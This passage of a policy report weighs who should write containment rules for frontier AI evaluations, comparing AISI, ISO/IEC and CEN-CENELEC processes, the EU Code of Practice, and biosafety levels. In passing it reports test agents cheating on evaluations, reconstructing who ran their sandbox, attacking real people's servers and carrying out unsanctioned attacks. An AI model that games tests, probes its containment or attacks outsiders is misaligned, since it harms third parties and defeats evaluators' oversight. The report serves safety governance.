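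AISI has also studied containment. In March 2026 it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's research history. After the incident it studied newer models, and in September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A rule-maker needs findings like this to decide when a new model requires stricter containment.

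Security agencies add knowledge that the labs lack. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and ASD has a similar role in Australia, so both can learn from secret sources how foreign states attack networks. This knowledge could help settle the argument over fidelity. If an agency knows that real attackers rarely depend on a certain online tool, evaluators lose little by leaving it out of a test. But most of the mistakes in 2026, such as Irregular's failure to check its internet connection, were too simple for classified knowledge to have made much difference.

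AISI's expertise did not protect it either. On 21 July 2026, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Four days later, agents in one of those evaluations began acting against real people. AISI's researchers had good evidence that models would look for ways around the rules of a test, but AISI still allowed open internet access based on an assessment made for earlier models. A containment standard written by the same experts would need to specify who acts on such evidence and by when.

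The institutes' other advantage is that they have no model to sell, so they don't lose revenue when a test delays a release. A finding that embarrasses a lab can even raise their standing. But governments have commercial interests too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, in a domestic market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An institute with that task might hesitate to write a rule that those firms found expensive. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted the industry and regulated it.

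### Access by permission

An institute without legal powers can lose access to models, as AISI did in September 2026. The White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. Hassabis proposed 30 days of government testing before release, so a similar interruption during that period could take up more than half of AISI's time with a model.

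During that period AISI announced that it had made its tests safer and was resuming them. Its reforms therefore did not affect its access to the newest American models. The labs' consent was not enough either, because a foreign government could ask them to withdraw it. A rule-maker in this position has to be careful about offending the labs and the White House, even if neither threatens it. AISI's October statement, which said it did not seek to mandate requirements, appeared as access was returning. AISI had never had the power to mandate anything, so it would be unfair to conclude that it softened the text for that reason, but an institute with secure access would not face the suspicion.

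If an institute lost access for longer, its knowledge would quickly become outdated. It could still test open-weight models without permission, but AISI found that on cyber tasks, recent Chinese ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that relied on them would be writing containment rules for older models, and rules for the most dangerous tests need to keep up with the strongest ones.

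Labs can also impose conditions on the institutes. Anthropic's requirements for outside testers appear to cover government bodies, and according to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would start assessing outside testers' requests for internet access and their conditions for stopping a test. This is good for safety, because a second organisation now has to agree before a government tester opens a connection. But it complicates the case for having AISI set the rules, since AISI would be writing standards for companies that already decide how it may test.

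### Rules for the institutes' own tests

An institute that wrote the containment standard would also have to follow it, and would have reasons to make it convenient. Strict isolation makes the institute's test results less complete. Staff who want the most realistic test are badly placed to decide alone how much realism is safe, even though they have no financial stake in the decision.

In explaining its incident, AISI correctly points out that giving agents internet access and turning off filters had been common practice in frontier evaluations. This makes its decision easier to understand. But that practice failed in 2026, and an institute can't treat a practice it helps to shape as an independent check on its own work.

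To its credit, AISI reported the incident within a week of discovering it, named the decisions it regretted and described the most serious actions in detail. It describes itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and notes that its own procedures caught the behaviour. It was more open than Irregular, a private company that refused to say whether other clients were affected. Still, AISI chose what to disclose and when to resume, much as Anthropic did. The NCSC, which helped, is part of the same government. METR was to provide an outside review, but AISI was still agreeing the review's scope when it published the report.

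### What critics would change

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would make AISI less dependent on early access to models. They want it to develop its free software into an industry standard, help the government define its requirements for testing firms, and let the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) certify the firms that meet them. One body would then help write the rules and another would check compliance, which would suit containment well, provided that UKAS or a similar body also inspected AISI's own test environment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that AISI would need a wider mandate from ministers, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

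However, if AISI moved its staff from testing to helping firms under this plan, its rules might become tidier but less well informed. It learned to distrust its old arrangements by testing the strongest models with their safeguards off. It could reduce the risk by continuing to test a few of the most capable models each year and collecting incident reports from everyone who tests the rest.

Other critics want governments to have real power. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from 2026, would have NIST and other federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. AISI has not asked for such powers, which keeps the labs cooperative but leaves them free to refuse.

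A less drastic remedy is to divide the work inside government. AISI could draft the parts that depend on watching models, such as how to design a monitor or write a solvable task. A security agency such as the NCSC or ASD could draft the rules on networks and credentials, and would have to approve any live connection for a government test. Neither would be fully independent of ministers, but the people who wanted a realistic test would no longer approve its live connections themselves.

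Direct access to the politicians who can change the law gives institutes a route to authority that labs and testing firms lack. AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. Labs will run many thousands of tests before then, and the agreement would probably set out principles and leave the technical rules to others.

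## Can formal standards organisations write the rules in time?

When governments agree on principles, they often leave the technical detail to formal standards organisations. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), work on AI through a joint committee called SC 42. Their European equivalents, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee called JTC 21. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and IEEE, a US-based association of engineers, also write standards for AI. None of these bodies has a model to sell, and laws and contracts around the world already refer to their documents. But they may not be able to finish a containment standard while it is still useful.

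### From proposal to publication

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one for each country. ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017, and the American member runs the subcommittee's secretariat. Under the current rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a standard goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries active in the committee vote on whether to start. Two thirds must agree, and in a large committee at least five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
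| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | No fixed length |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on a final text, with no more technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

The default periods add up to 44 weeks, not counting the time experts need to write the draft. A committee can shorten the first vote, skip the committee draft and, if the enquiry leads to no technical changes, skip the final vote. That would leave about 26 weeks plus the writing. Few projects go so smoothly, and ISO's public estimate for an ordinary standard is about three years. A project that has not reached its final vote after 36 months is dropped unless it gets a single extension of up to 12 months.

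ISO and IEC also publish two quicker kinds of document. A Technical Specification is for subjects that are still developing, and it needs one eight-week ballot after drafting. A Publicly Available Specification is for urgent needs and passes by a simple majority. It can be an existing text from an outside organisation, in which case the committee's chair can start the eight-week ballot directly. Both kinds can contain requirements as well as advice.

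CEN and CENELEC follow a similar path, with a public enquiry open to anyone interested and then a formal vote of the national members. Companies can join ETSI without going through a national body. At IEEE, a working group drafts the standard, and a separate group of volunteers must then approve it with at least 75% of the vote.

### Who sits on the committees

National bodies appoint most of the experts who write the drafts. In an ISO/IEC working group these experts act in a personal capacity, but their employers usually pay for their time. Companies also pay membership fees to the national bodies. A multinational with branches in several countries can join several delegations, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. One anonymous expert told the group about a meeting where people from seven countries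 gave much the same opinion and all turned out to have the same line manager.

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who described themselves online as involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Academia and think tanks made up 16%, and civil society 9%. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, however, the European Commission cited a 2025 survey of the committee's working groups in which more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and academia or were independent.

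Neither figure is a complete count. The campaigners could count only people who advertise their role, which consultants have good reason to do. The survey's "independents" may include people whom the campaigners classed as consultants. The committee's records don't settle the question, because its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and participants agree not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

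The campaigners wanted conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission answered that such rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. The same trade-off makes it hard to keep the labs out of drafting a containment rule. A standards committee handles it somewhat better than a lab consortium does, because a lab is only one member among many. The EU also funds some opposing voices, giving an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses in standards work on all subjects. These organisations come closest to representing the people who might be harmed if a test escaped containment.

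For containment, expertise is the more serious problem. Corporate Europe Observatory found Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google on JTC 21, so the committee has people who understand AI. But few people have tested frontier models with the safeguards off, and most of them have other jobs to do. Three years of meetings is a heavy commitment for a firm as small as Irregular. An ISO/IEC working group can invite an outside specialist as a guest, but only to two meetings. After that, a national body or a partner organisation has to appoint them.

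### Standards that come close

None of the prominent AI standards from these organisations sets requirements for containing a frontier model test, although a less visible draft may do so. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the general management of AI work within an organisation. Its other projects include standards on data quality and on measuring how well a system classifies or recommends things. The committee is also developing a series on testing AI, with a part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teaming part would be a natural place for a containment rule, but it mainly covers how to find faults in the system under test.

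JTC 21 is writing standards for what EU law calls high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These standards cover logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, which a containment standard would also need to cover, but they are meant to protect the people a finished product is used on.

ETSI has come closest. Its baseline security requirements for AI, published in 2025, include keeping separate environments for development and giving each user or program only the access it needs. This would help a lab that lets test agents share logins with research jobs, as OpenAI did. But the requirements are mainly meant to protect AI systems from attackers, so they don't cover a model that attacks someone else. IEEE has a standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, which covers how a machine should behave when something goes wrong, but it took from 2017 to 2024 to complete.

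The ETSI document is also the best evidence that formal bodies can work quickly. The British government published a voluntary code on AI security in January 2025, and ETSI turned it into a technical specification by April. It could move this fast because others had already written and debated most of the text.

### The AI Act as a test of speed

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, depends heavily on formal standards. The Act sets out broad duties, and the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write the technical detail. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's official journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

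The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In February 2025 it reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, level of technical detail and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). They also cut the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. A formal body that speeds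 up by consulting fewer people loses some of the legitimacy that justifies waiting for its standards.

By late October 2026, one of the requested standards had legal effect and the rest were still in development. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. Its draft went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025 (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*). CEN-CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The first standard therefore took about 41 months from the request to legal effect, including almost a year after the experts had a full draft.

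When the Commission sent its request, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4, then two months old. By the time EN 18286 took effect, the company had moved through GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. A rule about quality management can stay useful through that many changes, but a rule about which models may have an internet connection probably can't, since AISI's judgement on that point went out of date between one generation of models and the next.

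Partly because the standards were missing, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which will now apply in two steps, in December 2027 and August 2028. A containment law that depended on a formal standard could also be delayed, and labs would go on testing in the meantime.

The AI Act standards were hard to write. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, some of them touching on fundamental rights, and sent its request more than a year before the Act was final. Containment is narrower, and the people involved agree on much of it. A project limited to containment could well take half as long, but even 20 months from the Hugging Face break-in would run into March 2028.

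Borrowing an existing standard did not save time either. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve for quality management because the standard and the Act use "risk" differently. Broadly, the ISO/IEC standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to other people. A containment standard could likewise be written around either kind of risk, but one based on the lab's own interests would leave out the people it most needs to protect.

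No harmonised standard for containment is on its way. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the legal category that includes frontier models. Harmonised standards grew out of product safety law, and the Commission reviews them against a checklist under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Much of a containment rule is about how a company behaves before it has a product. That makes approval harder but not impossible, since EN 18286 shows that a standard about an organisation's procedures can pass.

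In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung urges the Commission to write some of the rules itself, as "common specifications", through a more open process. The Act allows this when standards fail to arrive, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write any. Under the Act's original text, the Commission would also have to request standards first, and it hasn't done so for frontier models.

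### The Code of Practice took nine months

The EU chose a quicker instrument for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including labs, campaigners and researchers. The work began on 30 September 2024, went through three public drafts and ended on 10 July 2025. It finished about ten weeks late but took little more than nine months.

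The Code is a promising model for a containment rule because its drafters did not work for the labs. The labs still had influence, because developers had their own workshops with the lead drafters, which campaigners criticised, and any lab could refuse to sign. Most of the leading labs signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter touches on containment in a few places. Signatories have to protect their models' parameters, and the chapter lists sandboxes among the measures against a model copying itself out. A lab could probably comply even while an agent with an open connection attacked a stranger's server, because the parameters would still be secure. Signatories also have to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days. If this rule had clearly covered Irregular's tests, officials might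 have learned of Google's case months earlier. But the five days start only when the signatory learns of the breach, and the report does not go to the victims.

It is uncertain how far the Code covers testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face may therefore fall outside the definition, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Anyone extending the Code to containment would have to close that gap first.

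Some of the Code's wording is also vague. Labs have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, but the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and proposes three levels of access, from sending the model questions to examining its inner workings. Better access makes containment more important. The paper appeared six months after the Code, an encouraging sign that researchers can define a vague term quickly, though no lab has to accept their definition.

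A lab that has signed the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't get the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. A lab that hasn't signed must still comply and show this in some other way. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so the Code has more force than the Frontier Model Forum's publications.

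### Duties that age slowly

A standard doesn't have to contain every detail, which is the best reply to the complaint that standards organisations are too slow. OpenAI, for example, replaced its 30-minute limit for dismissing an alarm with automatic pauses within three months. A standard that had fixed the limit would have been out of date by November, but one that required a test to stop when its boundary may have failed would have fitted both versions of OpenAI's rules.

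A formal standard could therefore hold the duties, and a shorter document that somebody can revise in weeks could hold the settings.

| Duty for the formal standard | Settings for a faster document |
|---|---|
| Keep outside connections closed unless a named person approves one | Which kinds of test and model may have a connection, and to what |
| Check the boundary before every test and record the result | How to check it, and which weaknesses to look for |
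| Monitor the test while it runs, and give someone the power to stop it | Which alerts stop a run, and how quickly |
| Keep records and search them for missed incidents | What to record, and how to search it |
| Warn affected outsiders and other clients by a fixed date | How to grade an incident's severity |

The Code of Practice already does something like this with risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the Code's requirement that each lab define its own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Labs therefore have to update their tiers as models improve, but the requirement stays the same.

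A standard made only of duties can turn into paperwork. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than on outcomes, which can make outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, warned that a company can tick every box and the harm may still be there. Irregular could have kept a complete written record of its test environment and still have been wrong about the connection. Some of the duties therefore have to be about results. "No traffic left the environment" is a requirement an inspector can test, and it would have made as much sense in 2023 as it does now.

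Splitting the rule also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the faster document. If the standard requires only that a lab follow current good practice on connections, then whoever defines good practice decides when a connection is allowed. If the committee left that definition to the labs, three years of its work would give formal status to rules the labs could quickly rewrite. The committee could instead put a public body such as AISI in charge of the settings, or require whoever maintains them to publish every change with its reasons.

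The duties need not wait three years either. If AISI and the Australian Signals Directorate merged their advice into one text by January 2027, SC 42's chair could put it to an eight-week ballot as a Publicly Available Specification, and it could be published by that spring. The committee could then work on a full standard while testers learned which parts of the short specification failed. The specification would need only a simple majority, which is weaker support than a full standard needs, and the voting countries might still reject it. But this route combines the institutes' experience with a formal body's reach, and the British code took much the same route through ETSI.

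### What formal status adds

Even if AISI can publish guidance within weeks, one reason to use ISO's slower process is the way it handles opposition. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a committee must respond to every comment it receives, and a party that objects persistently has a right to be heard and to appeal, but not a veto. A draft passes the enquiry if two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. In a ballot of 30 countries, eight would have to vote against the text to stop it, whereas a single lab could do so in a consortium that requires unanimity.

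Formal standards can also reach more countries than AISI's guidance. That guidance influences labs that value AISI's opinion, but a Chinese or American developer has no particular reason to adopt British government advice, and the White House has shown that it can interfere in AISI's dealings with American labs. The British, Chinese and American national standards bodies can all vote on an ISO/IEC standard. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments should also base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country that later decides to regulate testing would have a text to start from.

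A numbered standard is easy to cite in a contract. A bank that buys access to a model can require its supplier to meet a containment standard, as many customers already do with ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A lab could do the same with its testing firms. Harmonised standards have a stronger effect in the EU, where the Court of Justice has held that they form part of EU law.

That status affects public access to the standards. Most standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, and many people harmed by a test that escaped containment would never think to buy one. In 2024 the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because of their legal effects. The Commission holds that this applies only once it has cited a standard in the official journal. Until then, someone whose server an agent had entered could see the draft during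 the public enquiry, but not the working papers that explain why the committee had allowed the connection.

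## What do biosafety levels teach?

Biologists had to contain experiments of unknown danger fifty years before AI evaluators did. In the United States, scientists proposed the first rules for genetic engineering, the agency that paid for much of the research made following them a condition of funding, and local committees checked individual experiments. Much of that arrangement survives, and Anthropic has already tried to adopt part of it.

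### A pause, a meeting and a rule

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In 1974, leading experimenters agreed to suspend the riskiest work with recombinant DNA until somebody had assessed the hazards. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists in the field, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the work.

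The participants wanted most of the research to go ahead behind physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Each experimental plan would have to include its own containment. Protection would start high and change as techniques improved and the risks became clearer. The participants also thought nobody should do certain experiments yet, because no existing facility could contain them safely. The AI rules of 2026 mostly lack a category for tests that should not yet be run. Labs have described how to make a dangerous test safer, but they have rarely described when not to run it.

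The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued its Guidelines in June 1976, 16 months after Asilomar. Anthropic took less than six weeks to write its conditions for testers. The NIH's delay endangered few people because biologists held back from the riskiest experiments in the meantime. Competing AI companies are unlikely to wait that long. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days.

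The scientists at Asilomar were proposing rules for themselves, as the labs are now. This was more credible in biology because a microbe that gets loose usually infects the person at the bench first, so the scientists were protecting themselves as well as the public. An engineer whose agent breaks into a stranger's server faces no similar physical risk.

### From the microbe to the precautions

In 1984, NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the first edition of a manual that describes four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle infectious microbes.

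| Level | Example | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | A harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* | Hand-washing and an ordinary bench |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that could splash or create a mist |
| BSL-3 | The tuberculosis bacterium, grown in culture | All open work in a cabinet, two sets of doors, and air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated part of the building |

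A biosafety level describes precautions, while a separate ranking, the risk group, describes the microbe. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* puts the four microbes in the table in groups 1 to 4. The two numbers often match, but Lab Manager, a trade magazine, calls speaking of a Level 3 organism a "category error" that usually means somebody has skipped the risk assessment.

The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, teaches a five-step version of that assessment. Staff choose an initial level based on the hazards of the microbe, then examine the hazards of the procedure. Next, they set the final level and any extra precautions, check the team's skills and the condition of the equipment, and ask knowledgeable people to review the result. Because the level depends partly on the procedure, staff can handle a phlegm sample from a tuberculosis patient at BSL-2 if they avoid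 creating airborne droplets, but they need BSL-3 to grow the bacterium in culture.

The biosafety method would make AISI's principle of matching containment to risk easier to apply across organisations. Two teams that choose different levels can find the step where they disagreed, and each level comes with a known set of precautions.

Levels can also encourage lazy thinking. The World Health Organization blamed earlier editions of its laboratory manual for the misconception that a microbe's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level. The fourth edition, published in 2020, replaced the four levels with core requirements for every laboratory and stricter measures that depend on a risk assessment.

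### Who writes, who checks and who enforces

CDC and NIH still write the American manual, and more than 200 scientists and other professionals contributed to the current edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. In the foreword, the editors call it an advisory document and say they did not intend it as regulation, "although we recognize that some may use it in that way".

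Local committees do much of the checking. The NIH Guidelines require an institution to have a biosafety committee review its recombinant DNA work. The committee must have at least five members, at least two of whom have no other tie to the institution. Unlike a distant agency, the committee knows the building and the staff, but most of its members may be colleagues of the researchers whose plans they review.

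NIH enforces the Guidelines through its funding, which it can suspend or withdraw. An institution that accepts NIH support for recombinant DNA research has to follow them in all such research, including privately funded projects. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he treated two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval.

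Federal law goes further for the most dangerous microbes. The select agent rules cover a few dozen microbes and toxins that, as CDC told Congress in 2014, could pose a "severe threat to health". A laboratory must register before it holds one, whoever funds the work. It must also accept inspections, let the FBI screen its staff, and report any theft, loss or release. Breaches can lead to fines or prison. The rules also direct laboratories to consider the CDC and NIH manual when they write their safety plans, which gives an advisory text some legal weight.

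A rule-maker therefore doesn't need legal powers if someone else attaches consequences to its rules. This is encouraging for AISI, which has no legal powers.

ISO published ISO 35001, its standard for managing biological risk in laboratories, only in 2019, building on a European workshop agreement from 2008. An organisation that follows the standard has to assess its risks, give named people responsibility and investigate incidents, but the standard does not set the precautions for each biosafety level. Biology therefore has general duties in a formal standard and detailed precautions in a separate manual, and the same split might suit AI.

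The biosafety manual is revised too slowly to be a model for AI testing, however. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) dates the fifth edition to 2009 and the sixth to 2020. Work on the sixth had been under way since mid-2015, according to Potts's presentation on the revision, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Biologists can tolerate a five-year revision because the tuberculosis bacterium behaves much as it did in 2009, but a manual for AI tests that took as long to revise would have missed several generations of models.

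### The laboratory behind the garden hose

A private laboratory that takes no federal money and holds no select agents falls outside most of this system. Workplace safety law still protects its staff, and NIH invites companies to follow the Guidelines voluntarily. Some local governments have required more. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work in the city.

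The gap still exists. In December 2022, a code-enforcement officer looking for building violations in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed private laboratory with nearly 1,000 mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens.

Investors and customers pay for frontier AI models, so a condition on federal research grants would miss most of the field and barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic. The select agent rules are a better precedent because they apply to anyone who handles a listed hazard, whoever funds the work. But they depend on a law and on a list of hazards that a laboratory can check before it starts work.

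### American policy in 2026

Lists have become a problem in biology too, because a list of known pathogens cannot include one that nobody has made yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Some of this research makes viruses more infectious or deadly so that researchers can learn what might evolve in nature.

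In May 2025 the White House ordered new restrictions on dangerous research of this kind and promised them within a few months. Reason (2025) reported that by September the deadlines had passed without a policy, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virus research. The policy was approved on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Governments can be slow even when they set their own deadlines and don't need new legislation to act.

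NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a policy that bans federal funding for what it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research, restricts some international projects, and introduces independent assessments of projects that may be especially harmful. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move away from a limited list of pathogens towards the possible consequences of the research. People writing AI rules face the same choice between listing dangerous models and judging possible consequences, and a list would be out of date by the next release.

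Officials scheduled the policy to take effect in mid-November. According to the law firm Butler Snow, it imposes duties on researchers and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the policy may also affect privately funded research, but a funding ban does not directly bind someone who never applies for federal funding.

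Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) object that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. This resembles the argument for giving AI agents internet access in tests. In both cases, people accept a risk now to learn about a danger that may come later, and most of those who bear the risk don't make the decision.

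### Anthrax at the CDC

The best-documented failure of this system happened at the CDC, which helps write the manual. On 5 June 2014, a scientist in a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight select agents, including the anthrax bacterium, under BSL-3 conditions. According to the *CDC Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014), the extracts were for testing a technology that can identify bacteria quickly. The scientist was supposed to kill the bacteria before the extracts went to laboratories with lighter precautions. Staff moved the extracts without confirming that the bacteria were dead, and eight days later, bacteria were growing on a plate that should have been sterile.

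The CDC first counted 86 staff who might have been exposed to anthrax, and at least 52 took antibiotics, Medical Xpress (2014) reported. The CDC later narrowed the group to 62, according to CIDRAP's *CDC scales back risk group in anthrax lab breach*. Of these, 29 might have breathed in the bacteria and 33 had been in or near the affected laboratories, but nobody fell ill.

The BSL-3 room worked as intended, but several smaller decisions combined to cause a failure when material left it. The scientist used a sterilisation method that nobody had approved for the purpose, and didn't know the relevant research well enough. The laboratory had no written procedure covering both killing and moving the bacteria. The team also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have been enough.

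Anthropic and Irregular made a similar mistake when neither checked that the test environment was closed. Evaluators also sometimes make a mistake like the choice of strain, by giving a model a live connection when a simulated one would be enough to answer their question. A containment level wouldn't have prevented either error unless it required a check at each handover.

Biologists should have known about this kind of failure. In 2004, SARS virus that staff in a Beijing laboratory had not fully inactivated started a small outbreak that killed one researcher's mother. In 2015, a year after the CDC incident in Atlanta, the US Army discovered that its Dugway site had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories that expected dead samples. The select agent rules, which are binding, gained requirements on inactivation in 2017, three years before the manual, which is voluntary, gained an appendix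 on the subject.

CDC also enforces the select agent rules, so it was author, regulator and regulated laboratory at once. The Department of Agriculture was already inspecting CDC's select agent laboratories to reduce this conflict of interest. AISI would need a similar arrangement if it wrote a containment standard, though inspection by another department of the same government would only partly solve the problem. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2017 that the select agent programme was still not independent enough of the laboratories it oversaw.

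### Nobody knows the accident rate

GAO had been warning about fragmented oversight since at least 2009, when it found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking all the country's BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and that nobody knew how many there were. Several agencies oversaw the laboratories they each owned, funded or registered. In 2016 GAO looked at cases in which laboratories had failed to inactivate dangerous microbes. The select agent programme had counted ten between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found eleven more.

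Nobody can calculate an accident rate because there is no reliable count of either accidents or laboratories. The select agent programme comes closest to providing one. Between 2004 and 2010, its laboratories reported 639 possible releases and 11 infections among staff. Around 10,000 people had approved access at any time, so there was about one infection per 6,400 person-years. But some of those people handled live microbes daily and others hardly ever, and the figure excludes laboratories that work only with other microbes. It also doesn't measure how much safer BSL-3 is than BSL-2 for the same task. The levels are based on engineering, experience and common sense, and are probably much better than having none, but nobody has measured by how much.

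AI evaluators could quite easily improve on this, because they can log every test run, whereas biology laboratories don't log each time someone opens a tube. Anthropic's first review gave both the number of runs it had searched and the number of bad runs it found. A standard could require every tester to publish both figures for each type of containment. Within a year or two, outsiders might see whether stricter containment led to fewer incidents, which biologists still can't show with confidence. However, the accuracy of the figures would depend on how well testers searched their runs.

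### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison with biosafety is weakest at the first step of a risk assessment. Someone who orders a tuberculosis sample knows roughly what it can do, because doctors have studied the disease for over a century. Evaluators test a new model to find out what it can do, so they would have to choose a containment level before they had the information that should determine it.

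Part of biology has the same difficulty. In 2011, two research teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Neither could have known beforehand how well the altered virus would spread. Frontier model testing is closer to that kind of work than to routine work with a known microbe, so biosafety doesn't offer it a settled system to borrow. The US government has found this part of biosafety the hardest to settle, and went through a funding pause and three successive policies between 2014 and 2026.

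Models also change faster than microbes, and they can act on their surroundings to look for a way out, whereas a bacterium escapes through a torn glove only by chance. Because microbes behave consistently, engineers can design airflow and filters to contain them, and a safety cabinet that passed its yearly inspection is probably still sound a month later. A sandbox that held last month's model may fail to hold this month's, because the new model may find a flaw that the old one couldn't. The sandbox would therefore need a new inspection for each new model.

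In other respects, AI is easier to contain than a pathogen. Evaluators can stop an agent within seconds, keep a full record of what it did and restart the run from any point, but nobody can recall a virus once it has infected an airline passenger. Evaluators would lose some of this advantage if a model copied itself to outside machines.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

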